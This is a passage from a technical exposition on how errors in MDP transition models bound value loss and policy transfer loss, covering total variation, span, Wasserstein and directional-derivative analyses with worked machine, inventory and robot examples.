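3. Moving $\hat\pi$ to the true environment lowers its value by at most B: $V^{\hat\pi}_{P'} \ge V^{\hat\pi}_P - B$. (This is the fixed-policy bound, and the span in it is again that of $V^*_P$.)

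Together they give

$$V^*_{P'} - V^{\hat\pi}_{P'} \;\le\; 2B = \frac{2\gamma\,\delta\,\mathrm{span}(V^*_P)}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The factor of two covers the case where the model undervalues the best policy by B and overvalues the chosen policy by B. *Model approximation* states the last bound without the 2, but the constants imply that its "total variation" is the full L1 distance.

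For the machine with a failure probability of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 18. Using the tight fixed-policy bound in steps 1 and 3 instead gives 2 × 4.74 = 9.47. The operator who keeps running fast earns 5.26 when slow mode would earn 6, so the transfer loss is only 0.74. Two facts explain much of the gap between the bounds and this loss. Unexpected failures can only lower values, so step 1 needs no allowance for error, which reduces the bound to 4.74. No policy could have avoided losing 4 of that 4.74, which leaves the 0.74.

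Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, derive the sharper form directly. They work backwards from the end of the horizon and track how far the estimated values are from the optimal ones, and how far they are from what the computed policy really earns. If f is the bound on either error at the next step and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value there, the bound one step earlier is

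$$\gamma\delta V_{\max} + \gamma(1-\delta) f.$$

An adversary who wants to inflate an estimate moves probability δ to the best possible state. Since the estimate there is already at its ceiling, only the remaining 1−δ can carry errors from later steps. For an infinite horizon and rewards in [0,1], the recursion gives

$$V^*_{P'} - V^{\hat\pi}_{P'} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\delta))},$$

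which is exactly twice Lobel and Parr's bound for equal rewards. For T undiscounted decisions followed by a final reward, it gives

$$\frac{2}{\delta}\Big[\delta(T+1) - 1 + (1-\delta)^{T+1}\Big].$$

The factor of two is unavoidable in the worst case. Mastin and Jaillet construct a problem with a single choice between path A and path B. In reality, every step on path A has probability δ of leading to a jackpot, a state that gives the maximum reward from then on. The nominal model assigns that probability to a worthless state instead. Path B has the opposite error, with jackpots in the model and worthless states in reality. Small rewards along path A make the two paths look equally good in the model, and a tiny bonus tips the choice towards B. With δ = 0.05 and T = 10, both paths have an estimated value of about 2.38, but path A is really worth 4.75 and path B almost nothing. As the bonus shrinks,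 the loss comes arbitrarily close to the bound. Such a problem needs errors of the maximum size, in opposite directions, on the two options being compared, and Mastin and Jaillet consider tight cases unlikely in practice.

### Where the model needs to be accurate

The proof used the kernel error only through its effect on one function, the nominal optimal value function. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári state the bound in that form:

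$$\|V^*_{P'} - V^{\hat\pi}_{P'}\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\|(P'-P)\,V^*_P\|_\infty.$$

If the right-hand side is zero, $V^*_P$ also solves the Bellman equation of the true environment, and $\hat\pi$ is optimal there. The model's transition rows can still be completely wrong. Suppose that in the model, the working machine always goes to bay 1 of the workshop, while in reality it goes to bay 2, and the two bays are equally good. Then the TV error is 1 and the transfer loss is 0.

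The bound on the transfer loss depends on the value function at which the model error is measured. *Model approximation* shows that if the error in the one-step update is at most η at the nominal optimal value function, the transfer loss is at most 2η/(1−γ). If we know only that the error is at most η at the true optimal value function, the bound weakens to 2η/(1−γ)².

A small difference between the two optimal value functions doesn't by itself limit the transfer loss. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári point out that several papers on model-based methods bound only that difference. Suppose the operator's manual swaps the labels of the two modes, so that "fast" really earns 0.6 and "slow" really earns 1. The optimal value is 10 both in the manual and in reality, but an operator who follows the manual earns 6, a loss of 4.

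This only appears to conflict with a standard theorem that Csáji and Monostori quote from a textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. Under the theorem, a policy that looks one step ahead using an approximate value function V loses at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the sup-norm error of V, provided the look-ahead uses the true rewards and transition probabilities. An operator with the true labels and the manual's value function would choose correctly. A transferred policy did its look-ahead in the wrong model, so errors in that step can also add to its loss.

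### The optimal value is continuous, but the optimal policy can jump

At γ = 0.9, always running fast is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.9ε) when the machine fails with probability ε. This equals 6, the value of slow mode, at ε ≈ 0.074.

| Failure probability | Value of fast mode | Optimal value | Transfer loss | Twice the tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.90 | 6.90 | 0 | 6.21 |
| 0.074 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 | 8.00 |
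| 0.1 | 5.26 | 6 | 0.74 | 9.47 |
| 0.2 | 3.57 | 6 | 2.43 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 18 |

The optimal value falls smoothly to 6 and then stays there, but the optimal policy switches from always fast to always slow at a single point. Just past that point, the old policy loses almost no value because the two modes are worth nearly the same. The transfer bound guarantees this in general, since 2B goes to zero with the model error. Two nearly identical models can therefore have completely different optimal policies, and each policy will still do well in the other's environment. This makes the number of states in which a trained policy picks the "wrong" action a poor measure of the value lost to model error.

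We can also ask when the policy doesn't change at all. Define the action gap Δ as the smallest difference, over all states, between the action values of the best and the second-best action in the nominal model. Csáji and Monostori prove that their bounds on the optimal value hold for optimal action values too, and the same argument works with the span. So no action value moves by more than B. If the best action's value falls by B and a rival's rises by B, the order still holds as long as 2B < Δ. This gives the condition

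$$\delta \;<\; \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta}{2\gamma\,\mathrm{span}(V^*_P)},$$

under which $\hat\pi$ is still optimal and the transfer loss is exactly zero.

A working machine has nominal action values of 10 for fast and 9.6 for slow, so Δ = 0.4. The failed state doesn't count, since both actions have the same effect there in both environments. The condition guarantees that fast mode stays optimal for any TV error below 0.0022, but it actually stays optimal up to 0.074, which is 33 times larger. The condition allows for the two action values moving in opposite directions. In this example they fall together, because a machine that runs slow for one step then returns to fast mode and faces the same failures. At a failure probability of 0.05, the values are 6.90 for fast and 6.81 for slow, so fast mode is still better by 0.09.

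### A single unknown error

All of these bounds use the largest error over all state-action pairs, so they are useless for a simulator that has a TV error of 1 at one pair, even if it is perfect everywhere else. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) proves that such a simulator does not always save most of the work of learning in the real environment if nobody knows which pair is wrong.

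His illustration is a grid world in which a wall with a single gate separates the agent from a reward. Running into the wall ends the attempt. The simulator is wrong at one state-action pair, where it shows the gate as closed. No plan in the simulator reaches the reward, so the agent must try the wall segments one by one, as it would without a simulator. The number of real trials grows with the number of states. Opening a gate at the wrong place in the simulator doesn't help either, because after one failed attempt the simulator is corrected and its wall is closed again.

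Jiang's remedy is a condition of optimism. The optimal value in the simulator must be at least the true optimal value, and must stay so when we correct any subset of the wrong pairs. The algorithm then works as follows:

- Compute an optimal policy in the current model and run it in the real environment.
- If it earns about as much as the model predicted, stop and return it.
- Otherwise keep running the policy and recording transitions until some state-action pair has enough samples. Replace that pair's row with the observed frequencies, and plan again.

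For n wrong pairs, H steps per attempt and a target accuracy of α, the number of real attempts grows roughly as n²H⁴/α³, with no dependence on the number of states or actions. A pair counts as wrong if its TV error exceeds α/(10H²), and an attempt earns at most 1 in total. Estimating a whole row accurately takes more samples when there are more possible next states, so Jiang requires only that each new row give accurate expectations for the optimal value functions of the partially corrected models, of which there are at most 2ⁿ. If optimism fails, the policy still earns nearly as much as the lowest optimal value among those models.

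Whether experience can reveal a model error depends on the error's direction. The machine's nominal model is optimistic. If the true failure probability is 0.1, the operator expects 10 from fast mode, earns 5.26 on average, corrects the failure rate and switches to slow mode. If the nominal model instead has fast mode failing at every use, when in reality it never fails, the operator runs slow mode and earns 6, exactly as predicted. The transfer loss is 4, but no amount of data from slow mode will reveal it.

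### Costs without a ceiling

The span and sup-norm bounds also fail when values have no upper limit. Control engineers often minimise a cost that grows with the square of the distance from a target. The difference between the costs of two controllers then grows with the square of that distance too, so its supremum over all states is infinite. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, measure it relative to a weight function w(s) ≥ 1 instead:

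$$\|v\|_w = \sup_s \frac{|v(s)|}{w(s)}.$$

The contraction argument still works if the expected weight doesn't grow too fast from one step to the next. Bozkurt and colleagues call a policy stable if its expected cost per step is finite in the weighted norm and the expected weight of the next state is at most κ·w(s), for some κ with γκ < 1. The Bellman operator of a stable policy is a γκ-contraction in the weighted norm, so the fixed-policy bound holds with 1/(1−γκ) in place of 1/(1−γ).

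For example, let x be the distance from the target and x² the cost per step, with γ = 0.9. A controller reduces x by 10% per step in the nominal model but only 5% in the true environment. Its total discounted cost is 3.69x² in the model and 5.33x² in the true environment. Divided by w(x) = 1 + x², the difference is at most 1.64 from any starting point. The distance never grows, so κ = 1 and the weighted bound is 3.07, while the sup-norm bound is infinite.

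Earlier work usually required stability under every policy. Bozkurt and colleagues require it only for a few, chiefly the optimal policies of the two models, which leaves much more freedom to choose w. They show by example that a good weight can also give tighter bounds than the sup-norm when costs are bounded. But the guarantee is weaker at states where w is large. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári recommend giving large weights to states that policies seldom visit, since errors there matter little.

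### Long-run average reward

For systems that run indefinitely, planners often care about the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. Csáji and Monostori left open how model errors affect this criterion. Letting γ approach 1 in the discounted bounds doesn't directly give a useful bound, because 1/(1−γ) grows without limit.

Consider a fixed policy, with reward r(s) and next-state matrix P in the nominal model and r′ and P′ in the true environment. Assume that its nominal average reward g is the same from every starting state. The bias h(s) is the expected total by which the rewards from s onwards exceed g per step. (If the process cycles periodically, take the long-run average of the partial sums.) It satisfies

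$$g + h(s) = r(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s)\,h(s').$$

A state has a higher bias than another if starting there gives a head start. Let μ′(s) be the long-run share of time that the policy spends in s in the true environment. Average the equation over μ′, and use the fact that one more step under P′ leaves μ′ unchanged. The result is an exact identity for the true average reward g′:

$$g' - g = \sum_s \mu'(s)\Big[r'(s) - r(s) + \sum_{s'}\big(P'(s'|s) - P(s'|s)\big)h(s')\Big].$$

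The shares μ′(s) sum to 1, so no horizon factor appears, and

$$|g' - g| \;\le\; \|r'-r\|_\infty + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{span}(h)\,\|P'-P\|_1.$$

Here ½‖P′ − P‖₁ is the TV error. The nominal model's average reward must be the same from every starting state, but the true environment's may vary. The same bound holds for the optimal average reward if the nominal optimality equation has a solution with a constant average, and h then comes from that solution. The transfer loss is again at most twice the bound.

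When failed machines return to work with probability 0.1 per step, the fast policy has a nominal average reward of 1 from either state. A machine that starts failed loses 1 per step for an average of 10 steps, so the span of the bias is 10. At a failure probability of 0.01, the bound allows the average reward to fall by ½ × 10 × 0.02 = 0.1. The machine is actually failed for 0.01/0.11, or 9.1%, of the time, so the average reward falls to 0.909.

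Without repair, the condition fails because no constant g exists: in the nominal model, the average reward of fast mode is 1 from the working state and 0 from the failed state. Any positive failure probability eventually stops the machine for good, which reduces the average from the working state from 1 to 0. The optimal average drops from 1 to 0.6, the average for slow mode, so an operator who keeps running fast loses 0.6. The discounted problem approaches this jump gradually as γ approaches 1. Slow mode becomes the better choice at a failure probability of (2/3)(1−γ)/γ, which is 0.074 at γ = 0.9, 0.0067 at γ = 0.99 and 0.00067 at γ = 0.999.

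Very slow repair is nearly as bad as no repair. With a repair probability of 0.001, the span of the bias is 1,000, and a failure probability of 0.01 lowers the average reward of fast mode from 1 to 0.09.

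## Which small contaminations matter most?

The bounds so far give the largest loss that a model error of a given size could cause. An event that stops a machine for one step therefore gets the same bound as an equally likely event that destroys it. A planner deciding which rare events to add to a simplified model needs to tell the two apart, because data on rare events are expensive to collect. Kern and colleagues therefore study how fast the value changes when a particular event enters the model.

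Let Q be a kernel that describes the event, and mix it into the nominal kernel P with a small weight ε. The directional derivative of a policy's value, or slope for short, is

$$D^\pi(s) = \lim_{\varepsilon \downarrow 0} \frac{V^\pi_{(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q}(s) - V^\pi_P(s)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For small ε, the value changes by about ε times the slope. The policy stays fixed while the environment changes, whereas policy-gradient methods do the reverse.

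### One replacement at a time

Take a task of N steps without discounting. The distribution over states after k steps comes from multiplying k transition matrices, each equal to $P^\pi + \varepsilon(Q^\pi - P^\pi)$. Multiplying out gives the nominal distribution, plus terms with a single factor of ε, plus terms with ε² or higher powers. In a term with a single ε, the difference Q − P replaces P at exactly one step. The higher powers vanish when we divide by ε and let it shrink, so only the single replacements count. With rewards included, this gives the theorem of Kern and colleagues for a fixed policy:

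$$D^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\sum_s \Pr(s_k = s)\sum_x \big(Q^\pi(x|s) - P^\pi(x|s)\big)\,V^\pi_{k+1}(x).$$

Here $\Pr(s_k = s)$ is the nominal probability of being in state s after k steps, and $V^\pi_{k+1}(x)$ is the nominal value of the remaining steps from state x. Each term describes a process that follows P up to step k, makes one transition under Q, and then follows P again. The kernels and the policy may differ from step to step.

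A single backward pass computes the whole sum. Start with a slope of 0 at the end and apply

$$D^\pi_k(s) = \sum_x \big(Q^\pi(x|s) - P^\pi(x|s)\big)V^\pi_{k+1}(x) + \sum_x P^\pi(x|s)\,D^\pi_{k+1}(x).$$

This is the usual recursion for a value function, with the change in the value of the next state in place of the reward.

Suppose the machine runs fast for 10 steps and Q makes it fail. A failure after the first step loses the remaining 9 units of reward, a failure after the second step loses 8, and a failure after the last step loses nothing. The slope is −(9 + 8 + … + 0) = −45, which matches the coefficient of δ in the linear bound for 10 steps.

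The theorem also covers infinite state spaces and unbounded rewards, if a weight function limits how fast rewards and expected future weights can grow. The theorem's conditions always hold in a model with finitely many states and actions.

### The slope in a discounted problem

The theorem is for finite horizons, but the exact identity for a fixed policy gives the discounted version directly. With P′ = P + ε(Q − P), the identity becomes

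$$V' - V = \varepsilon\gamma\,(I-\gamma P'^\pi)^{-1}(Q^\pi - P^\pi)\,V.$$

Dividing by ε and letting it go to zero turns P′ into P:

$$D^\pi = \gamma\,(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}(Q^\pi - P^\pi)\,V.$$

Both the visits and the values now come from the nominal model, so the planner only needs to know Q about the true environment to compute the slope. Combining nominal visits with nominal values gives the correct slope, but it overstates the loss if used as a formula for the exact amount.

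At γ = 0.9, the nominal machine makes 10 discounted visits to the working state, and a failure lowers the value of the next state from 10 to 0. The slope of always running fast is therefore 0.9 × 10 × (0 − 10) = −90. With rewards in [0,1] and this discount factor, no event in any problem can have a steeper slope, because 90 is the simulation lemma's multiplier for transition errors. At a failure probability of 0.01, the first-order estimate of the value is 9.1 and the exact value is 9.17. At 0.05, they are 5.5 and 6.90. The estimate is too low because it overcounts failures in the same way as the simulation lemma.

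We can bound this kind of error. Subtracting εD from the exact change leaves

$$V' - V - \varepsilon D^\pi = \varepsilon^2\gamma\,(I-\gamma P'^\pi)^{-1}(Q^\pi-P^\pi)\,D^\pi,$$

which is at most ε²γ·span($D^\pi$)/(1−γ) in absolute value. For the machine, the slope is −90 from the working state and 0 from the failed state, so its span is 90. The bound on the error is 0.081 at ε = 0.01 and 2.03 at ε = 0.05. The actual errors are 0.074 and 1.40.

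### Ranking single transitions

Suppose the event is a single new transition from state s to state y under the action a that the policy takes in s. Its slope is

$$\gamma \; d(s)\,\Big[V(y) - \sum_x P(x|s,a)\,V(x)\Big],$$

where d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s in the nominal model. Apart from the constant γ, the influence of a transition is the frequency with which the policy reaches its starting point, multiplied by the change in continuation value.

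Both factors appear if the machine has a start-up step that earns 1 and leads to the working state. The total value is still 10, with one visit to start-up and 9 discounted visits to the working state. The operator is considering three events: a permanent failure during start-up, a permanent failure while the machine is running, and a jam, which can happen only while it is running. A jam stops the machine for one step, so a jammed machine is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

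| New event | Discounted visits | Change in continuation value | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent failure while running | 9 | −10 | −81 |
| Permanent failure at start-up | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| One-step jam while running | 9 | −1 | −8.1 |

A jam does a tenth as much damage as a permanent failure at start-up but has nine times as many chances to happen, so the two matter almost equally per unit of probability. To decide what to model, the operator should multiply each slope by a plausible probability for the event. By this estimate, a jam in 10% of running steps lowers the value by about 0.81, ten times as much as a permanent failure in 0.1% of running steps.

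For a fixed policy, the slope is linear in Q − P, so to first order the effects of several rare events add up. The formula also applies to small errors that aren't contaminations, with the difference between the true and nominal kernels replacing ε(Q − P). In the earlier parcel example, where early deliveries became rarer, the expected value of the next state falls by 0.35, and the planner multiplies this by γ and the discounted number of shipments.

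### When the planner can switch policies

The optimal value has a slope too. Kern and colleagues prove that it is the largest slope among the policies that are optimal in the nominal model:

$$D^*(s) = \max_{\pi \text{ optimal under } P} D^\pi(s).$$

A policy that is clearly worse than the best one can't overtake it after a small enough change, so only the policies tied for best matter. Among those, the planner switches to the one that gains most, or loses least, from the event. If no policy attains the optimal value exactly, the theorem uses the largest slope among policies within a small tolerance of optimal, in the limit as that tolerance shrinks to zero. For costs instead of rewards, the smallest slope replaces the largest.

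If the nominal model has only one optimal policy, the optimal value has the same slope as that policy's value. Re-optimising then gains nothing to first order, so a planner can rank events without solving a new problem for each. In the nominal machine model, always running fast is the only optimal policy from the working state, so the slope is −90 whether or not the operator may switch modes.

The situation is different when fast mode already fails with probability 0.074, where both modes are worth 6. If the failure probability rises from there, the value of always running fast falls by 32.4 per unit of probability, but an operator who switches to slow mode still gets 6. If the failure probability falls, the operator keeps running fast and gains value at the same rate. The optimal value therefore has a kink at 0.074, with a slope of −32.4 on the left and 0 on the right. Above 0.074, an operator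 who can't switch loses value at the full rate, so the transfer loss starts to grow there.

The slope in the original model can't be used to predict the kink. At a failure probability of 0.1, the first-order estimate of the optimal value is 1, but the true value is 6. Above 0.111, the estimate is negative, even though non-negative rewards can't produce a negative value.

### Comparing infinitely many events

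Comparing two slopes makes sense only if both first-order estimates are accurate at the same small ε. For a finite list of events, we can use the smallest ε that any of them requires. But an infinite list, such as price falls of every possible size, might have no single ε that is small enough for all of them.

Fréchet differentiability requires the estimates to become accurate at a common rate over every bounded family of kernels Q. TV distance never exceeds 1, so the requirement covers all kernels at once under this distance. Hadamard differentiability requires a common rate only over relatively compact families, in which every sequence of kernels has a convergent subsequence. Both also require the slope to change continuously with Q, so a slightly wrong description of the event gives only a slightly wrong slope.

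For a fixed policy, Kern and colleagues prove the stronger Fréchet property. The terms the estimate omits all contain at least two replacements of P, and a single bound of order ε² covers them for every Q in the family. For the optimal value, they prove only the Hadamard property. With infinitely many policies, some can be worse than the best one by an arbitrarily small amount, and how small ε must be before they stop mattering can depend on Q. In a relatively compact family, finitely many kernels approximate all the others, so the required ε does not shrink to zero.

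Kern and colleagues don't know whether the Fréchet property holds for the optimal value, but they doubt it, because a supremum over infinitely many quantities is not in general Fréchet differentiable. In models with finitely many states and actions, the set of all kernels is compact, so the two properties coincide and the question doesn't arise. Both properties can hold where the value has a kink, because ε only approaches zero from above and the definition does not require the slope to be linear in Q − P.

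### Missing customers and market crashes

Kern and colleagues apply the method to a supplier who sells one product over three periods. The store holds at most 4 units. Each unit sells for 8, costs 2 to order and costs 1 per period to hold, and each order has a fixed cost of 4. Demand in each period is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and the supplier loses any sale that the stock can't cover. In the first two periods, the optimal strategy is to refill the store to 4 units whenever one unit or none is left. In the last period, the supplier orders 2 units if the store is empty and nothing otherwise.

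The model assigns zero probability to demands of 0 and 4. The table gives the slope for adding each of these demands to every period.

| Starting stock | Optimal expected profit | Slope for demand 0 | Slope for demand 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.53 | −34.09 | 16.03 |
| 1 | 18.53 | −34.09 | 16.03 |
| 2 | 23.13 | −39.81 | 14.00 |
| 3 | 26.11 | −37.39 | 15.61 |
| 4 | 28.53 | −34.09 | 16.03 |

A period without customers loses the supplier 2.1 to 2.8 times as much as an equally likely period of unusually high demand gains. Kern and colleagues conclude that the supplier should check the assumption that demand is never 0 more carefully than the assumption that it is never 4.

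The estimate is accurate here even for a fairly large change. If the store starts empty and each period has a 5% chance of no demand, the estimate predicts that profit falls from 16.53 to 14.83. Solving the changed model gives a profit of 14.80 under the old strategy and 14.83 after re-optimising.

In the financial example, an investor divides wealth each month for a year between a safe bond and a risky asset. The asset has a drift of 5% and a volatility of 20% per year. The investor maximises the expected utility $y^\alpha$ of final wealth y, discounted at the bond's rate of return. A smaller α means more risk aversion. The new event is a shock in one given month, in which the asset's price either halves or rises by half. Under the nominal model, the probability of a monthly fall of at least half is below 10⁻³⁰, and that of a rise of at least half is below 10⁻¹⁰.

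Kern and colleagues find that the loss from the price fall exceeds the gain from the rise at every level of risk aversion. With α = 0.5, a bond that returns 1% per year and starting wealth of 1, their formula gives slopes of about −0.30 for the fall and +0.23 for the rise. A 1% chance of the fall would lower the expected utility from 1.015 to about 1.012. The month of the shock doesn't matter, and trading quarterly or weekly instead of monthly changes the slope very little. The slope is proportional to the number of months in which a shock can happen. If the bond's drift is at least the asset's, the slope is zero because the investor doesn't hold the asset.

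Kern and colleagues also report that very risk-averse investors are hardly sensitive to the shock, but at the 1% bond rate this result depends on the units. At that rate, every investor puts all their wealth into the asset, whatever their α, and the slope shrinks because $y^\alpha$ becomes nearly constant as α approaches 0. For the price fall, the slope is −0.16 at α = 0.25 and −0.42 at α = 0.75. When the slopes are converted to the certain amount of wealth that would give the same utility, they are −0.66 and −0.56, so the more risk-averse investor is slightly more sensitive. The choice of units doesn't change how events rank for one investor, but comparing investors requires a common unit.

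### What a slope cannot certify

An error with a slope of zero can still be harmful. Suppose the machine can overheat. In the nominal model it never does, and an overheated machine would earn 1 and return to normal after one step. In the true environment, a normal machine overheats with probability ε per step, and an overheated machine breaks down permanently with probability ε. Overheating has a slope of zero because the nominal model gives an overheated machine the same value as a normal one. The breakdown has a slope of zero because the nominal machine never overheats. The slopes sum to zero even though the two errors together can break the machine, because a slope counts only one replacement at a time and a breakdown requires two.

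With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, always running fast is worth 9.31 instead of 10. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 52.9 instead of 100. The planner can detect the danger by computing the slope from every state, including states the nominal process never reaches. The slope from the overheated state is −9 at γ = 0.9, which makes the span of the slope 9. The error bound above then limits the loss to at most 0.81, and the actual loss is 0.69.

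Errors about unused actions can also have a slope of zero. In the pessimistic model where fast mode fails every time, the optimal policy is to run slow, so slightly correcting the fast row doesn't change the optimal value. The optimal value stays at 6 until the failure probability falls below 0.074, and it reaches 10 when the model is fully corrected.

The ranking also covers only the events the planner has described. A bound that depends on the distance between the old and new distributions avoids this limitation because it does not require specifying Q. Yang, Chen and Xu (2026) derive such bounds for decisions over a fixed number of stages in *Stability Analysis of an Integrated Multistage Stochastic Programming and Markov Decision Process Problem*. Their model separates random effects inside the system, such as transmission losses in a power grid, from outside influences, such as wind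 speed, that may depend on their own past values.

Yang and colleagues bound how much errors in the internal distributions can change the optimal value and the set of optimal decisions. They measure the error at each stage by the Kantorovich metric, also called the Wasserstein distance. The bounds for external influences use this metric and a related measure of discrepancy. Such bounds cover changes in all directions, but they don't show which of two errors at the same distance matters more.

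Changes in the optimal decision are harder to bound than changes in the value, because a small error in the model can make the optimal policy change abruptly. Any bound on how far the optimal decision moves must therefore depend on how much better the best decision is than the alternatives in the nominal model.

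## When is total variation the wrong measure of model error?

Suppose a robot moves along a one-metre track towards a charger and earns 1 − x per step, where x is its distance from the charger in metres. In the simulator, each step takes the robot from x to 0.5x. In the true environment, it always stops one centimetre short of that point, at 0.5x + 0.01.

The two rows each put all their probability on a different position, so the TV distance is 1. At γ = 0.9, Lobel and Parr's bound then allows the robot's value to fall by 9 out of a maximum of 10. The actual loss is 0.16, because the robot ends up two centimetres from the charger. TV measures how much probability moves but not how far, so an error of half a metre would have the same TV distance.

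Using the actual span of the nominal value function doesn't help. The value falls from 10 at the charger to 8.18 at the far end of the track, a span of 1.82, so the bound is 0.9 × 1 × 1.82 × 10 = 16.4. That is 100 times the actual loss, because the bound allows for an error of one metre but the real error is one centimetre.

### Distances built from test functions

A transition error affects the value only through the expected value of the next state. Müller, in *How Does the Solution of a Markov Decision Process Depend*, builds a whole family of distances on this fact. (The journal version appeared in 1997 as *How Does the Value Function of a Markov Decision Process Depend*.) Choose a class F of test functions, and let the distance between two distributions p and q be the largest difference between their expectations of any function in the class:

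$$d_F(p,q) = \sup_{f\in F}\big|\mathbb{E}_p f - \mathbb{E}_q f\big|.$$

If V/c belongs to the class F for some positive number c, the error in the expected value of V is at most c·d_F(p,q). The smallest such c depends on F, and different choices of F give different well-known distances.

| Test functions | Distance | Smallest c | Robot's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on some event, 0 elsewhere | Total variation | Span of V | 1 |
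| 1 up to a threshold, 0 beyond it | Kolmogorov | Total rise and fall of V | 1 |
| Slope at most 1 | Wasserstein | Steepest slope of V | 0.01 |
| max(x − t, 0) for some t | Stop-loss | Steepest slope, if V is increasing and convex | 0.01 |

Müller turns any of these distances into a bound for a finite number of steps. With equal rewards, the bound $g_n(s)$ on the change in the optimal value with n steps left satisfies

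$$g_{n+1}(s) = \gamma\,c_n\,d(s) + \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}_{P'}\big[g_n(s')\,|\,s,a\big], \qquad g_0 = 0,$$

where d(s) is the largest distance between the nominal and true rows at state s, and $c_n$ is the smallest c for the nominal value function. The bound keeps a separate error for each state, so errors in states that no action can reach from s do not count.

Replacing total variation with Wasserstein distance doesn't change the bound for the machine that is either working or failed. If its two states are at distance 1, the Wasserstein and TV distances between any two rows of the transition matrix are equal, and the steepest slope of V equals its span. A distance that accounts for how far apart states are helps only when some of the wrong states are nearly as good as the right one.

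### When the direction of the error is enough

Sometimes a planner knows that a model is pessimistic but not by how much. For this case, Müller uses a class of test functions to define an order on distributions. A distribution p is below q if no function in the class has a higher expectation under p than under q. When the class consists of all increasing functions, this means that q shifts probability towards higher states relative to p.

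Suppose every row of the nominal kernel is below the corresponding true row, and the value functions of both models stay in the class. Then the nominal optimal value is a lower bound on the true optimal value at every state. A policy that is optimal in the nominal model also earns at least its nominal value in the true model. Müller proves this for finitely many steps and notes that most of his results extend to infinite horizons.

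For the machine, the state "failed" ranks below "working". An operator who plans with a failure probability of 0.05 expects a return of 6.90 from fast mode at γ = 0.9. If the true probability is 0.02, the same policy returns 8.47. The operator therefore needs only an upper limit on the failure probability to get a lower bound on the policy's value. A second model that uses a lower limit on the failure probability would give an upper bound on the optimal value.

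Müller's job-search example uses a different order. A searcher sees offers one at a time and can stop at any point and take the best so far. The value is increasing and convex in that best offer, so offers with the same average but a wider spread are worth more. Suppose there are two offers, with no discounting and no cost of looking. The searcher gets 0.5 if each offer is certain to be 0.5, and an average of 0.75 if each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The stop-loss distance between the two offer distributions is 0.25, which gives a bound of 0.5 on the difference in value. The Wasserstein distance is 0.5 and gives a bound of 1.

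The stochastic order can't compare any two different demand distributions when a store pays a fixed cost for every delivery, because too many functions have the known shape of the store's optimal cost. Müller instead shows that the cost function has a limited slope. Over three periods without discounting, the optimal cost changes by at most 6 times the Wasserstein distance between the demand distributions, multiplied by the larger of the holding and shortage costs per unit. The bound doesn't depend on the fixed delivery cost.

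### The Wasserstein bound

The Wasserstein distance W is the least average distance over which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of V, its steepest slope: the values of two states at distance d differ by at most L·d. Moving probability over an average distance W then changes the expected value by at most L·W. If W is the largest distance over all state-action pairs, the one-step error is at most γLW, and the contraction argument behind the span bound gives

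$$\|V^*_P - V^*_{P'}\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,L\,W}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) proves this bound for continuous states and actions. For the robot, L = 1.82 and W = 0.01, so the bound is 0.164, which equals the loss.

The bound requires a finite L. Suppose the reward changes by at most L_r per unit of distance. Suppose also that if two states are at distance d, the same action leads to next-state distributions within Wasserstein distance L_P·d. One Bellman update then turns a function with slope at most L into one with slope at most L_r + γL_P·L, and taking the maximum over actions doesn't make it steeper. Starting from the zero function and repeating the update gives

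$$L \;\le\; L_r\big(1 + \gamma L_P + (\gamma L_P)^2 + \dots\big) = \frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_P}, \qquad\text{provided } \gamma L_P < 1.$$

The optimal policy itself can still jump from one action to another between neighbouring states.

The robot has L_P = 0.5 because each step halves its distance to the charger, which also halves the gap between any two starting positions. The table varies L_P for a robot that starts at the charger and stops if it reaches the far end of the track. In the true environment, each step multiplies the distance by L_P and adds one centimetre.

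| L_P | L | Wasserstein bound | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 100 | 9 | 2.01 |
| 1.2 | infinite | none | 2.94 |

At L_P = 1 the robot neither corrects nor amplifies its errors, and the bound again contains the factor 1/(1−γ)² of the simulation lemma. At L_P = 1.1 the bound is no better than the TV bound of 9. At L_P = 1.2, small differences grow faster than discounting shrinks them. The loss still goes to zero with the offset, but no longer in proportion to it. Cutting the offset from 1 cm to 0.1 mm reduces the loss only from 2.94 to 0.27.

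Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, reach the bound for a process with a single action by following the error forward in time. After n steps, the predicted and true distributions are at most W(1 + K + … + K^{n−1}) apart, where K is the smaller of the model's L_P and the environment's. So it is enough for one of the two to be smooth. Discounting and adding gives γL_rW/((1−γ)(1−γK)), and they show that this is tight when the dynamics are deterministic and linear and the reward is linear. (They state the theorem for K below ½, but the sum in their proof converges whenever γK is below 1.)

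Asadi and colleagues suggest limiting the Lipschitz constant of a neural-network model during training, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents this as one way to control compounding errors. But a smooth model can't be accurate everywhere if outcomes in the environment change abruptly between nearby states. Asadi and colleagues describe a small grid world where a wall can stop an agent on one square while an agent on the next square moves away, so agents that started one square apart end up two apart. This gives K = 2, and the condition fails for any discount factor of 0.5 or more.

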